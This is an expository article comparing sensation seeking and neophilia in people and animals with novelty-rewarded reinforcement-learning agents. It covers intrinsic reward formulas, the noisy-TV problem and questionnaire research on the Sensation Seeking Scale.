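# What sensation-seeking research in humans and animals suggests about novelty-driven AI agents

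## What novelty seeking means in people, animals and artificial agents

Novelty seeking is the tendency to approach things because they are new. Psychologists study it in people mainly as a personality trait called sensation seeking, and biologists study it in animals by presenting unfamiliar objects, foods and places. Computer scientists have built a version of it into some artificial agents (programs that choose actions in a game, a simulation or the physical world) by adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. People and animals also have mechanisms that limit or end this attraction, such as fear of the new. It is an open question which of these mechanisms novelty-seeking artificial agents have or need.

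In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues placed a strange object in an arena that their mice already knew. All 26 mice initially approached it nose first, with their tails behind them, and then backed away. Only some mice later turned their tails to the object and stayed.

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, and earns 0.005 points for each map coordinate it has not yet visited in the current playthrough. Without those points, it never got far past the starting town. With ten times as many points per coordinate, it did almost nothing but explore, avoided even battles and menus because they used up steps, and rarely beat the game's first major opponent. A similar project,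 *PokeRL* (2026), awards 1 point for a new tile and 10 for a new map, and subtracts a little for standing still or moving in loops. The 2025 program's coordinate reward has no equivalent of the mouse's hesitation, because a new coordinate earns 0.005 points whatever is standing on it.

### Traits that resemble one another and come apart

*Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity* (Wong, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) describes sensation seeking as the pursuit of "varied, novel, complex, and intense sensations and experiences", even when this has drawbacks. The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman introduced the concept, and researchers still measure it with his Sensation Seeking Scale. Many activities that attract high scorers are safe. Risk-taking, by contrast, is the behaviour of choosing an option that may end badly, whatever the motive. For example,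 a commuter who speeds down the same road every morning takes a risk without experiencing anything new.

Impulsivity is a disposition to react quickly and without planning, with little regard for consequences. Researchers disagree about whether sensation seeking is a form of impulsivity. *Why Do We Take Risks?* describes a scheme that counts it as one of five impulsive traits, which also include a lack of perseverance. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* treats the two as separate, on the grounds that people who act without thinking tend to have weaker working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind and use it) and sensation seekers do not.

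Data from Wong and colleagues favour treating sensation seeking and impulsivity as separate traits. Among 527 adults, the two scores correlated at only r = 0.17, so each trait accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The same people chose repeatedly between pictures that earned points and sometimes set off a spinning, coloured animation. They generally avoided the pictures whose animation was hardest to predict. This avoidance was weaker in high sensation seekers and stronger in impulsive people. Each effect is small and only just reaches significance, but the evidence that the two effects differ is stronger (p = 0.004).

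*Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, found no accepted definition of curiosity, but it did find growing agreement that curious behaviour seeks or reacts to information and serves no outside goal. For instance, people will risk a mild electric shock for a chance to learn how a magic trick works. The review also distinguishes novelty from surprise, two triggers of curiosity that people conflate in everyday speech. Novelty depends on how rarely someone has encountered a stimulus, while surprise depends on how poorly the context predicted it. In the repeating sequence AAABAAAB, the letter B is more novel than A because it is rarer, but it doesn't surprise anyone who has learned the pattern. If the letters are drawn at random in the same proportions, B becomes surprising as well. A related signal, information gain, measures how much an observation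 changes the observer's expectations of what comes next.

Biologists divide animals' responses to new things into neophilia, which is attraction to new objects, places or foods, and neophobia, which is avoidance of something because it is new. Rivas-Blanco, Gonnet-dit-Revel and colleagues (2025) describe the usual tests in *Neophilia in wolves and dogs*. To measure neophobia, experimenters put food beside an unfamiliar object and time how long the animal holds back. To measure neophilia, they present the object without food, so that newness is the only reason to approach. An animal can score high or low on both, and *Seizing opportunities*, a study of Goffin's cockatoos, adds that different genes may regulate the two.

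The tests distinguish these traits less clearly than the definitions do. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) point out in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* that an animal that is slow to enter an unfamiliar place may be frightened, or may just have little drive to explore. They also argue that no stimulus is wholly new to any animal, because the brain immediately compares it with past experience. If they are right, novelty always depends on a memory and a measure of similarity, and anyone who builds a novelty-seeking machine has to choose both.

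Wolves are a fair example of a cautious explorer. In an earlier experiment that Rivas-Blanco and colleagues describe, wolves took longer than dogs to approach a new object and then spent longer with it. In their own comparison of ten wolves and six pack-living dogs, the wolves' recorded contacts with the object were again longer, averaging 10.4 seconds against the dogs' 5.8, but both approached it about equally soon. These animals were hand-reared and had long experience of human-made test equipment, which may have reduced their fear. *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds* traces the common assumption that fearful animals explore less to experiments that tested each animal in a single trial, which may miss animals that hold back at first but explore thoroughly a few days later.

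Research on animal personality calls the opposite type, a reckless creature of habit, "proactive". *Behavioural Type Affects Space Use in a Wild Population of Crows* describes proactive animals as bold and quick to act under stress, but also quick to form routines that they keep to when their surroundings change. *Factors Influencing Individual Variation in Farm Animal Cognition* similarly describes them as fast to learn in a new situation but poor at adapting when a rule they have learned changes. Staying with a choice in this way, sometimes after it has stopped bringing rewards, is called perseveration. The label "creature of habit" fits only in part, since these animals do explore early and fast but are slow to start exploring again.

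### Reinforcement learning and rewards for novelty

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen, and picks an action, such as pressing a button. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training makes an action more probable when more reward followed it than the agent predicted, and less probable when less did.

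The quantity to maximise is usually a discounted sum of future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Pleines and colleagues set γ at 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. Their agent played for tens of thousands of steps at a time. A distant victory therefore has almost no influence on the opening moves, and designers add smaller rewards along the way.

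Extrinsic reward is reward for the task itself: food for an animal, money for a volunteer in an experiment, or the 2 points that the Pokémon agent receives for each battle won or story step completed. Intrinsic reward is reward that an agent generates internally, for example on reaching a state it has rarely seen. The commonest arrangement adds the two,

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward,

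with β setting the weight of the second. The coordinate points in Pokémon are a borderline case of intrinsic reward, since they depend on where the agent has already been but the designers' own code keeps the record. They do show how much hangs on the weight. At the original setting one completed event was worth 400 new coordinates. After the tenfold increase it was worth 40, and exploration crowded out the rest of the game.

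Modirshanechi and colleagues cite evidence that partly separate neural pathways handle information and reward, and that people switch between pursuing one and the other more flexibly than a fixed sum of the two would allow. Brains therefore probably do not rely on such a sum. Modirshanechi and colleagues favour models in which several policies, each with its own reward, compete to control action.

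People, animals and artificial agents all have to choose between exploration, trying uncertain options to learn about them, and exploitation, using the best option already known. Peterson (2021) gives the example of a bee that can return to the best flower it has found or try others that may hold more pollen or none. A program can explore by acting at random now and then, but this is very slow when reward comes only after a long chain of correct actions. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that people in such tasks reach the reward up to a hundred times faster than randomly searching agents. One remedy is to give the program a bonus for novelty. A novelty-driven agent is one whose training or choice of action includes a reward for novelty, surprise or learning. Such agents imitate neophilia, the attraction to novelty, which is one side of the animal response. According to *Individual differences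 in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, work on novelty in reinforcement learning has mostly modelled neophilia, and few computational studies deal with neophobia, the fear of novelty.

Most language-model agents are not novelty-driven in this sense. A language model is a network trained to predict text, and it becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line, and let it work through a task step by step. Much of the variety in its behaviour comes from sampling, in which the model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws one at random. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that the word "curiosity" should apply only to systems that maintain a model of what they are investigating, improve that model from what they find, and use it to choose the next action.

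That is a proposal about vocabulary, but agents' behaviour is consistent with it. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the working environments of language-model agents. On one set of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. One exception to the general rule about training is CDE, a method described in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), which computes curiosity rewards from a language model's uncertainty and adds them during reinforcement learning. Whether a given language-model agent counts as novelty-driven therefore depends on how its developers trained it, not on whether its behaviour looks exploratory.

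### Three tests for a counterpart

Superficial similarities between animals and programs are easy to find. A mouse stops exploring an object when it loses interest, and a program stops exploring when it runs out of steps. Before calling part of an artificial agent the counterpart of a biological mechanism, a researcher should be able to answer three questions about that part.

The problem test is whether the agent faces the problem that the mechanism solves. In *Causality in the human niche*, a paper on causal reasoning, Lange and Kording (2025) argue that human thinking suits people's environment, goals and constraints, which they call the human niche, and that a machine can benefit from human-like traits when its own niche is similar. The same reasoning applies to fear of novelty. Akiti and colleagues suggest that animals need a default estimate of threat because "death or significant injury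 prevent learning". An agent that restarts after every fatal mistake can keep learning, so it does not have that problem, at least during training.

The component test requires identifying the part of the agent that produces novelty seeking, such as a term in the reward, a stored variable or a module. Similar behaviour alone is not enough.

In the intervention test, researchers change that part and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. The crudest intervention is to remove the part, which both neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call ablation. Akiti and colleagues destroyed one group of dopamine neurons in mice, and more of the animals went on to make bold, tail-exposed contact with the new object. Pleines and colleagues removed the coordinate reward, and their agent stayed near home. The prediction has to be specific. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that interference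 anywhere on the path from the senses to movement will disrupt behaviour, so disruption alone is weak evidence of what a part is for. The same caution applies to artificial networks.

A working counterpart passes all three tests. A counterpart is at best plausible if the agent faces the problem but nobody has built the component, or nobody has tried altering it.

### Habituation in animals and in an early robot

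Habituation occurs when a response to a repeated stimulus fades for reasons other than tired muscles or dulled senses. Biologists have found it in sea slugs, toads, cats and people. *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes a small wheeled robot with habituation built in, which turned towards new lights. This robot is a convenient first case for the tests.

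Limited capacity is a problem for both animals and the robot. An animal that responded fully to every ripple and shadow would have little capacity left for anything else. The robot had four light sensors and so little memory that the network sorting its inputs could hold only twelve artificial neurons.

The component is easy to name. Each sensor fed a novelty filter, which matched the recent pattern of light to one of the twelve neurons. That neuron passed its signal on through a connection of strength y, which changed according to an equation taken from earlier work on animals:

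τ · dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here S is the stimulus, y₀ is the connection's original strength, and τ and α are constants that set how fast it weakens and recovers. While the stimulus lasts, S pulls the strength y down; when it stops, the first term brings y back towards y₀. In the example that Marsland and colleagues plot, y₀ and S are both 1 and α is 1.05, and the strength falls towards 0.05. Raising α to 1.2 makes it level off near 0.17. The robot turned towards whichever sensor gave the strongest signal, if that signal exceeded a "boredom threshold" of 0.4.

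The experimenters could switch off the recovery, which they called forgetting. They put the robot in featureless surroundings and introduced a steady light, then a slowly flashing one, then a faster one. The robot turned to each in order, with or without forgetting. When they then switched the steady light off, the robot turned back towards where it had been if forgetting was on, but otherwise did not respond. The equation predicts this because the robot had habituated to darkness at the start, and darkness could count as new again only if the connection for it had recovered since.

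Habituation therefore passes the test, though in a very small world. Marsland and colleagues record whether the robot turned but give no counts of repeated trials, and they chose lights that were easy to tell apart. The design was also flawed because each filter kept its own record, so the robot would turn towards a flash it had already met if the flash fell on a different sensor. To fix this, they had the robot rotate through a full circle after each discovery, pausing every 90 degrees, until all four filters had learned the scene.

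The Pokémon agent uses a cruder mechanism than habituation. It gets the full reward the first time it visits a coordinate and none on later visits. This does part of what habituation does, because it stops the agent from collecting the same points indefinitely. But the reward disappears at once instead of fading gradually, and it returns only when the game restarts.

### Lasting differences between organisms and programs

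Some differences between artificial agents and animals hold for nearly every mechanism these tests might cover. Engineers can copy an agent and train it on the copies' combined experience, whereas a mouse learns mostly from what happens to its own body. Pleines and colleagues, for example, ran 32 instances of the game at once and pooled 65,536 steps of experience for each round of training, so a mistake in one instance could improve the policy used in all of them.

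Engineers can also reset an agent, so its mistakes need not be final. When every Pokémon in the player's party has fainted, the player reappears at the last healing centre visited. In ForageWorld, the simulated landscape of the Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, an agent that starves or is killed by a predator starts again in a newly generated arena. Such an agent can learn what is deadly by dying many times, whereas an animal needs some expectation of how dangerous new things are before it meets them. The contrast weakens once an agent leaves the simulator, since resetting the agent does not repair a smashed robot or restore a deleted file that had no backup.

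Animals' and agents' rewards also have different origins. In the evolutionary accounts that Modirshanechi and colleagues review, selection shaped animals' internal rewards over many generations because those rewards helped populations survive, though the reviewers add that such accounts are hard to test. An agent's rewards come from its designers, who adjust them until the behaviour looks right. The *PokeRL* penalties ended up between −0.02 and −0.2 after several rounds of adjustment, small enough not to swamp the positive rewards. Designers also decide what counts as new. The mice in Akiti and colleagues' arena noticed a strange object in a place they knew well. An agent rewarded only for reaching new coordinates would get no reward for investigating an object in a place it had already visited.

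## How novelty rewards are calculated and why noise can capture them

### Why exploring can pay

Designers reward novelty because trying an unfamiliar option can raise an agent's later earnings. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines. One is known to pay 1 with a probability of 0.5. Nobody has tried the other, and its probability of paying 1 is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A first try of the new machine therefore also earns 0.5 on average.

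With one turn left, the gambler gains nothing by trying the new machine, because there is no later turn in which to use what the try reveals. With two turns, it is better to try the new machine first. Half the time it pays, which raises the best estimate of its probability of paying to 2/3, so the gambler plays it again. The other half of the time the estimate falls to 1/3, and the gambler goes back to the known machine. The expected total is

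0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.083

against 1.0 for playing the known machine twice. With three turns the advantage doubles (about 1.667 against 1.5). With very many turns, the gambler can find out which machine is better at little cost and earn close to 0.625 a turn.

Exploration is therefore worth more when more of the future remains, and it can be worthwhile even when the new option looks worse. If the known machine paid 55% of the time, a gambler with one turn should play it, but a gambler with two turns would do slightly better by starting with the new one (an expected 1.108 payouts against 1.1). In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ has a similar effect to the number of turns. An agent that gives later rewards almost no weight gains almost nothing from information.

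In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths treat human curiosity as an approximate solution to the problem of choosing what to learn. A learner cannot study everything, so it should study whatever most increases the value of its knowledge, which depends on what it will encounter again. For example, a few phrases of Portuguese are more useful to someone moving to Lisbon than to someone changing planes there.

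### Four signals that can serve as rewards

The gambler can calculate the exact value of exploring because there are only two machines. That calculation is impractical in a large environment, so designers reward a simpler signal.

One such signal is novelty. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1950 that new stimuli arouse a drive to explore them, and that this drive weakens with exposure. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, use a formula with the same property. If an agent has made T visits to an environment with N possible states, and C(s) of those visits were to state s, then

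p(s) = (C(s) + 1/N) / (T + 1)

novelty = −log p(s)

The 1/N term keeps the novelty of a never-visited state finite.

Surprise requires a model that predicts what will happen next. If the model gives probability P(s′ | s, a) to reaching state s′ after action a in state s, then

surprise = −log P(s′ | s, a)

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this type in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes his agent as earning more the further its prediction of the next observation was from what it observed. Prediction error and surprise are closely related, and many programs use the squared error in place of the logarithm.

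Gruaz and colleagues calculate information gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the old predictions to the new ones:

information gain = Σ P_old(x) · log [P_old(x) / P_new(x)]

The sum is over every possible next state x. The gain is zero if the observation leaves the predictions unchanged, no matter how rare or unexpected it was.

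Learning progress is the improvement in the model's predictions. Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991 too. If e is the prediction error on some experience, θ₁ the model before a training step on that experience and θ₂ the model after it, then

learning progress = e(θ₁) − e(θ₂)

A designer must also choose which memory to compare the agent's experience with. *CIG* (2026) separates lifelong rewards, which use everything the agent has ever encountered, from episodic ones, which use only the current attempt. The coordinate points in Pokémon are episodic. Counting states also fails with camera images, because two images are almost never identical. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, therefore have a network compress and reconstruct each image, and measure novelty by the quality of the reconstruction. They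 measure surprise by the error in predicting the next compressed image. They add the two to form the intrinsic reward, with no term for noise the agent could never learn to predict.

### A lever, a button and 50 images

A hypothetical example shows the effect that omission can have. An agent faces a screen with two controls. A lever always shows the same picture, and a button shows one of 50 other pictures, chosen with equal probability. The agent has spent a long time using the controls, half of it on each.

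The lever's picture has been on the screen half the time, so its novelty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. The button's 50 images have shared the other half, so each has been on the screen 1% of the time and has a novelty of −log 0.01, or about 4.6. The lever's surprise has dropped to zero, but the button's stays near 3.9, or −log(1/50), because knowing that the images are random doesn't help predict the next one.

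Information gain shrinks as either control is used. By the formula above, the first use of either gives a gain of 0.62. After 100 button presses that show each image twice, the next press gives about 0.002, and after 1,000 presses spread evenly across the images, it gives about 0.00002. The lever's gain is below a millionth after 100 uses. Learning progress also disappears, at least on average, once the model's predictions stop improving.

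An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore keep pressing the button for as long as it runs. This is called the noisy-TV problem, in which random events capture the agent without teaching it anything useful. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a perfect model doesn't prevent this, because the agent's expected reward then equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness.

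An agent rewarded for novelty does hardly any better. As it presses the button more, the button's images become more familiar and the lever's picture becomes rarer, until all 51 pictures appear equally often and the agent is pressing the button 98% of the time. If the designer had defined a state as the control the agent last used, the same reward would have led it to divide its time evenly between the button and the lever. Novelty rewards are vulnerable to noise when the noise produces things the agent counts as new states.

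*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a case in which a distraction prevents an agent from learning something it could have learned. A machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display, which shows digits and colours drawn by a random rule the agent already knows. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. The agent can observe the alarm either way. An agent that inspects misses nothing, because it could generate equivalent digits and colours by tossing coins. If the alarm never rings, an agent that plays will not find this out, however long it waits.

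Even so, playing always earns the most surprise reward, and in any run of at least 64 steps, one standard reward for rarity also favours playing. More training would not help, since an agent that learned to maximise either reward perfectly would make the same choice. Viteri and colleagues show that some versions of information gain can also go wrong. Rewarding the undiscounted total of information gained avoids the problem if there are finitely many ways the world might be and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability.

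### Noisy televisions in real experiments

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward, and many of the agents learned to play well. Their Super Mario Bros. agent found 11 levels. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent learned to keep the ball in play because losing every life brought back the original wall, which its model already predicted well. The researchers suggest that game designers usually put something new wherever they want players to go, so agents that seek novelty often play well.

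Burda and colleagues did not see noise capture an agent in these games, so they built a test for it. They used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that agents left the television only when their surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than the next channel.

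The television was an artificial addition, but *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a natural equivalent in Bank Heist, an old Atari game in which the player drives around mazes robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, which exploded at moments it couldn't predict.

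The source of noise does not have to be truly random either. Burda and colleagues note that a weak model, or information hidden from the agent, has the same effect. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot that stops to watch another robot because it cannot infer the other robot's goal. Such cases may be the more serious problem for agents working outside a simulator, since they will meet far more things that are too complicated for them than things that are random.

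### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Researchers divide an agent's uncertainty into a reducible part, which more experience would remove, and an irreducible part, which no amount of experience would. An ideal curiosity reward would pay only for the first. Mavor-Parker and colleagues approximate this with a network that predicts both the next observation and how much that observation is likely to vary. The reward is

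prediction error − η × predicted variance

where η sets the size of the deduction. Once the network has learned that the television is unpredictable, the two terms roughly cancel.

In small mazes with a television that the agent could switch on, agents with this reward explored almost as widely as they did without the television, while agents rewarded for plain prediction error explored far less. Two other methods resisted noise less reliably than researchers had assumed. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network and rewards the agent wherever the copy is poor. It failed in these mazes when the television was present. The second method rewards disagreement among an ensemble of models, because the models should come to agree about anything they can learn. It worked in the mazes but did badly in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when an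 action could replace the game's picture with an unrelated photograph.

The subtraction is sensitive to one setting, which controls how readily the network treats its errors as noise. With a good value for the mazes, the agent reached 100 different states without the television and 92 with it. With a value ten times higher, it reached 85 without the television and 5 with it. Variance estimates are also least reliable for unfamiliar inputs, which an exploring agent constantly encounters.

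Mavor-Parker and colleagues took their inspiration from the neuroscientists Yu and Dayan, who had proposed that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals expected uncertainty. The variance estimate is an identifiable component of the artificial agent, and agents without it fall into the trap. Acetylcholine's role is less certain because neuroscientists have not settled whether it signals reducible or irreducible uncertainty. Until they do, nobody can say that it does the same job as the variance estimate.

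### Rewarding progress

Rewarding learning progress should solve the problem without estimating noise, since a model cannot keep getting better at predicting random patterns. Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black-and-white pixels. In the other half, each cell showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the error in the agent's predictions for the half with fixed patterns.

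| Reward during exploration | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

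Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward did much better than his prediction-error reward but worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to two measurement problems. A single before-and-after comparison is very noisy, and early in training the "after" model is still a poor guide to how predictable a place will eventually become. The two results for random network distillation again show how much the outcome depends on what the agent treats as its state.

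Their own method, in the second row from the bottom, trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain once learning has finished, and rewards the agent for any error above that estimate. The second network's task is easier than the first's because it has to learn only how hard each cell is to predict, not what the cell displays. Its estimate for the random half came within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps. The method also tends to correct itself. If the estimate for a random cell is too low, the cell keeps producing rewards, so the agent keeps returning and gathers the data that raise the estimate.

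A grid with no walls makes random movement unusually effective, however, and Bhaskara and Wang have not tried the method anywhere more complicated. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a similar idea on harder tasks. Their reward is

expected error of the previous model − actual error of the current model

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. A second network supplies the first term by averaging over many past errors. They prove that a one-sample version can be negative even when the agent has learned something, which fits the poor showing of one-step learning progress on the grid. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is zero only when information gain is zero and never falls below a fixed multiple of it. That is a lower bound, so a larger reward does not always mean that the agent has learned more.

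In a three-dimensional maze, agents using this reward visited the most places when one wall displayed random pixels, and also when standing still brought up random photographs. In the plain maze, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better. Hou and colleagues then measured how much of a simulated driving task the agents explored. Agents using the new reward explored 77% without noise and 67% with it. An ensemble fell from 91% to 61%, and the variance-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues fell from 33% to 13%. The new method's small lead over the ensemble under noise is within the variation between runs. Without noise it explored clearly less than the ensemble, which seems to be a drawback of its resistance to noise and might make it a poor choice for a predictable environment.

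The agent's behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very hard to find, looks more like animal curiosity. The intrinsic reward declined as the agent became familiar with the rooms it could reach, then jumped when it entered a new area after about 20 million steps. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration under noise as an open problem. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* also describes one popular approach, compressing observations so that noise doesn't affect surprise, as an open problem.

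### Moderate uncertainty and progress in people

Psychologists also had reasons to doubt that people simply seek whatever is newest. Berlyne argued in 1960 that stimuli hold attention best when they are neither too simple nor too complex. George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory offers an explanation. It holds that curiosity arises when people notice a gap in what they know, so it is strongest in those who know a little about a subject and weaker in those who know nothing or nearly everything. In one experiment that Dubey and Griffiths review, people were most curious about the answers to trivia questions when they were moderately confident they knew them. Loewenstein's theory doesn't easily explain why people also approach things they know nothing about.

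The learning-progress theory of curiosity applies Schmidhuber's idea to people. It predicts that they will avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard, because neither brings much improvement. Dubey and Griffiths object that a person could make progress on many things at any moment, and the theory does not rank them by usefulness or effort. They argue that whether novelty or moderate uncertainty is the better guide depends on the structure of the environment, so theories based on each need not conflict.

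Direct evidence for the learning-progress theory is mixed. In an earlier experiment with 64 games of varying difficulty, adults' reports of how much they had improved did not predict which game they chose next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, suspected that people judge their own progress poorly, so they calculated it from participants' errors instead. The 55 participants guessed where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. Some characters were more erratic than others, and correct guesses earned nothing. Learning progress predicted when participants switched to another character (p = 0.005), while the effect of novelty on switching was not significant (p = 0.09). Poli and colleagues conclude that both factors guided exploration overall and that people tended to avoid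 extreme uncertainty. If so, learning progress is one of the stronger candidates for a mechanism that people and programs share, though the human evidence is correlational because the study did not alter the mechanism.

### Which reward works best

Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in simulation, including novelty, surprise and information gain. Their agents moved through randomly generated environments of 100 states, arranged as rooms and corridors. Some environments had a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to leave. Others had a "source" room with exits to many distant places, or a room where each action led to a random neighbouring state. The researchers scored each agent on how many states it discovered, how accurate its model of the environment became and how evenly it spread its visits.

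The ranking changed with both the environment and the score. In environments with a sink, novelty worked best for discovering states, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every action and many actions led back to the sink. In environments with a source room, building an accurate model required returning to that room to test its many exits, but novelty-seeking agents avoided it because they had already visited it so often. Surprise-seeking agents spent much of their time in the random room. In another set of environments with a sink, novelty was among the best rewards when the other states formed a single line and among the worst when they branched like a tree.

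Empowerment rewards an agent for being in states where its actions have a large and predictable effect. It performed badly throughout. Until an agent has learned what its actions do in a new place, it calculates that it has no control there, so these agents stayed where they had already been. This behavior resembles fear of novelty, although the reward does not represent danger.

Across 135 types of environment, information gain was on average the best reward for discovering states and building a model, and novelty was the best for visiting states evenly. Gruaz and colleagues then combined them:

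reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, agents did nearly as well on all three scores as agents using the best single reward, and occasionally better. The combination also helped them find extrinsic rewards. Information gain was most useful when the extrinsic reward was present from the start, or when it appeared later and the agent learned where it was. Novelty was most useful when the reward appeared later unannounced, because an agent that keeps visiting every state will find it sooner. An α of 0.75 was close to the best in all three cases.

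These agents had advantages that a robot or a game-playing program usually lacks. They remembered every transition perfectly, and the researchers tuned the randomness of their choices separately for each combination of reward, score and type of environment. The noise was also mild, because the random room only moved agents among states they could already count. Rewarding a mix of novelty and information gain would not keep an agent from getting stuck on the button with 50 images. As the agent learned how the button worked, the information term would shrink towards zero, leaving novelty as the only reward, and the agent would again spend 98% of its time pressing the button.

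## Questionnaire, twin and gene studies of sensation seeking

Designers set how strongly novelty influences a program by choosing the weight on its novelty reward. Psychologists cannot look up such a weight for a person, so they have mostly estimated novelty's influence by asking people about themselves. Researchers now ask language models similar questions, although it is less clear what the answers measure.

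### From the isolation chamber to the questionnaire

In the late 1950s, Marvin Zuckerman and his colleagues put volunteers in an isolation chamber with almost no sensory stimulation. Some became anxious or bored, and others hallucinated or had trouble thinking. No existing test predicted who would react in which way, so the researchers wrote one, the first Sensation Seeking Scale, which appeared in 1964.

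The version in widest use dates from 1978 and has 40 items, ten for each of four subscales. Each item pairs two statements, and the respondent picks the one that fits better. A pair might contrast wanting to try parachuting with wanting to stay in the plane. Zuckerman's group chose this format to discourage people from simply giving the more respectable answer. Maples-Keller, Berke and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Sensation Seeking and Its Empirical Correlates*, describe the subscales as follows:

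- Thrill and adventure seeking is the wish to do physical activities that produce unusual sensations.
- Experience seeking is the wish for new experiences through the mind and senses, as in music, travel or an unconventional life.
- Disinhibition is the pursuit of excitement through parties, sex and alcohol.
- Boredom susceptibility is a dislike of routine and restlessness when little changes.

The subscales correlate at 0.21 to 0.62, so people with the same total score can have quite different subscale scores. Experience seeking is the subscale closest to neophilia. Thrill seeking can involve very little novelty, as when someone makes a five-hundredth parachute jump.

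### Optimal arousal and what replaced it

Zuckerman first explained the trait by proposing that each person feels best at a particular level of arousal, or bodily and mental alertness. In this account, high sensation seekers are usually below their best level and look for stimulation to reach it, so they should stop looking once they get there. Some findings fit this explanation. Maples-Keller and colleagues report that a low resting heart rate predicts later sensation-seeking scores, and that high scorers feel sadder than low scorers when they listen to peaceful music.

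Drinking fits the theory less well. Alcohol is a depressant, so people who are short of arousal should have little use for it, yet high scorers drink more than others. A defender of the theory could reply that people often drink at parties, which are stimulating.

By 2000 Zuckerman was looking elsewhere for the trait's origins. *Personality and risk-taking* (2000), which he wrote with Michael Kuhlman, sets out a "biosocial" model and discusses three biological markers: the gene for the D4 dopamine receptor; monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and related chemical messengers; and whether the brain's electrical response grows or shrinks as a stimulus becomes more intense. The older theory is easier for an engineer to copy because it specifies a target and a rule for stopping, whereas the markers only indicate where to look for a mechanism. Sensation seeking also does not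 simply rise or fall with the amount of dopamine. In one study that Maples-Keller and colleagues cite, healthy men with either low or high scores had less dopamine available than men with average scores.

### How well scores predict behaviour

Researchers have compared sensation-seeking scores with many kinds of risky behaviour, mostly self-reported, and with results from laboratory gambling tasks. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a virtual balloon earns a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money earned on it is lost. *Individual Differences in Risky Decision Making* (2014) pools 22 studies of this task, with 2,120 participants. The other figures below come from the review by Maples-Keller and colleagues.

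| Behaviour | Correlation with sensation seeking | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risky driving | 0.30 to 0.40 | Typical range in a review of 40 studies |
| Alcohol use | 0.26 | Meta-analysis |
| Risky sex | 0.15 to 0.19 | Meta-analysis |
| Antisocial behaviour | 0.14 | Meta-analysis |
| Risk-taking in the balloon task | 0.14 | Meta-analysis |
| Pathological gambling | −0.03 | One study |

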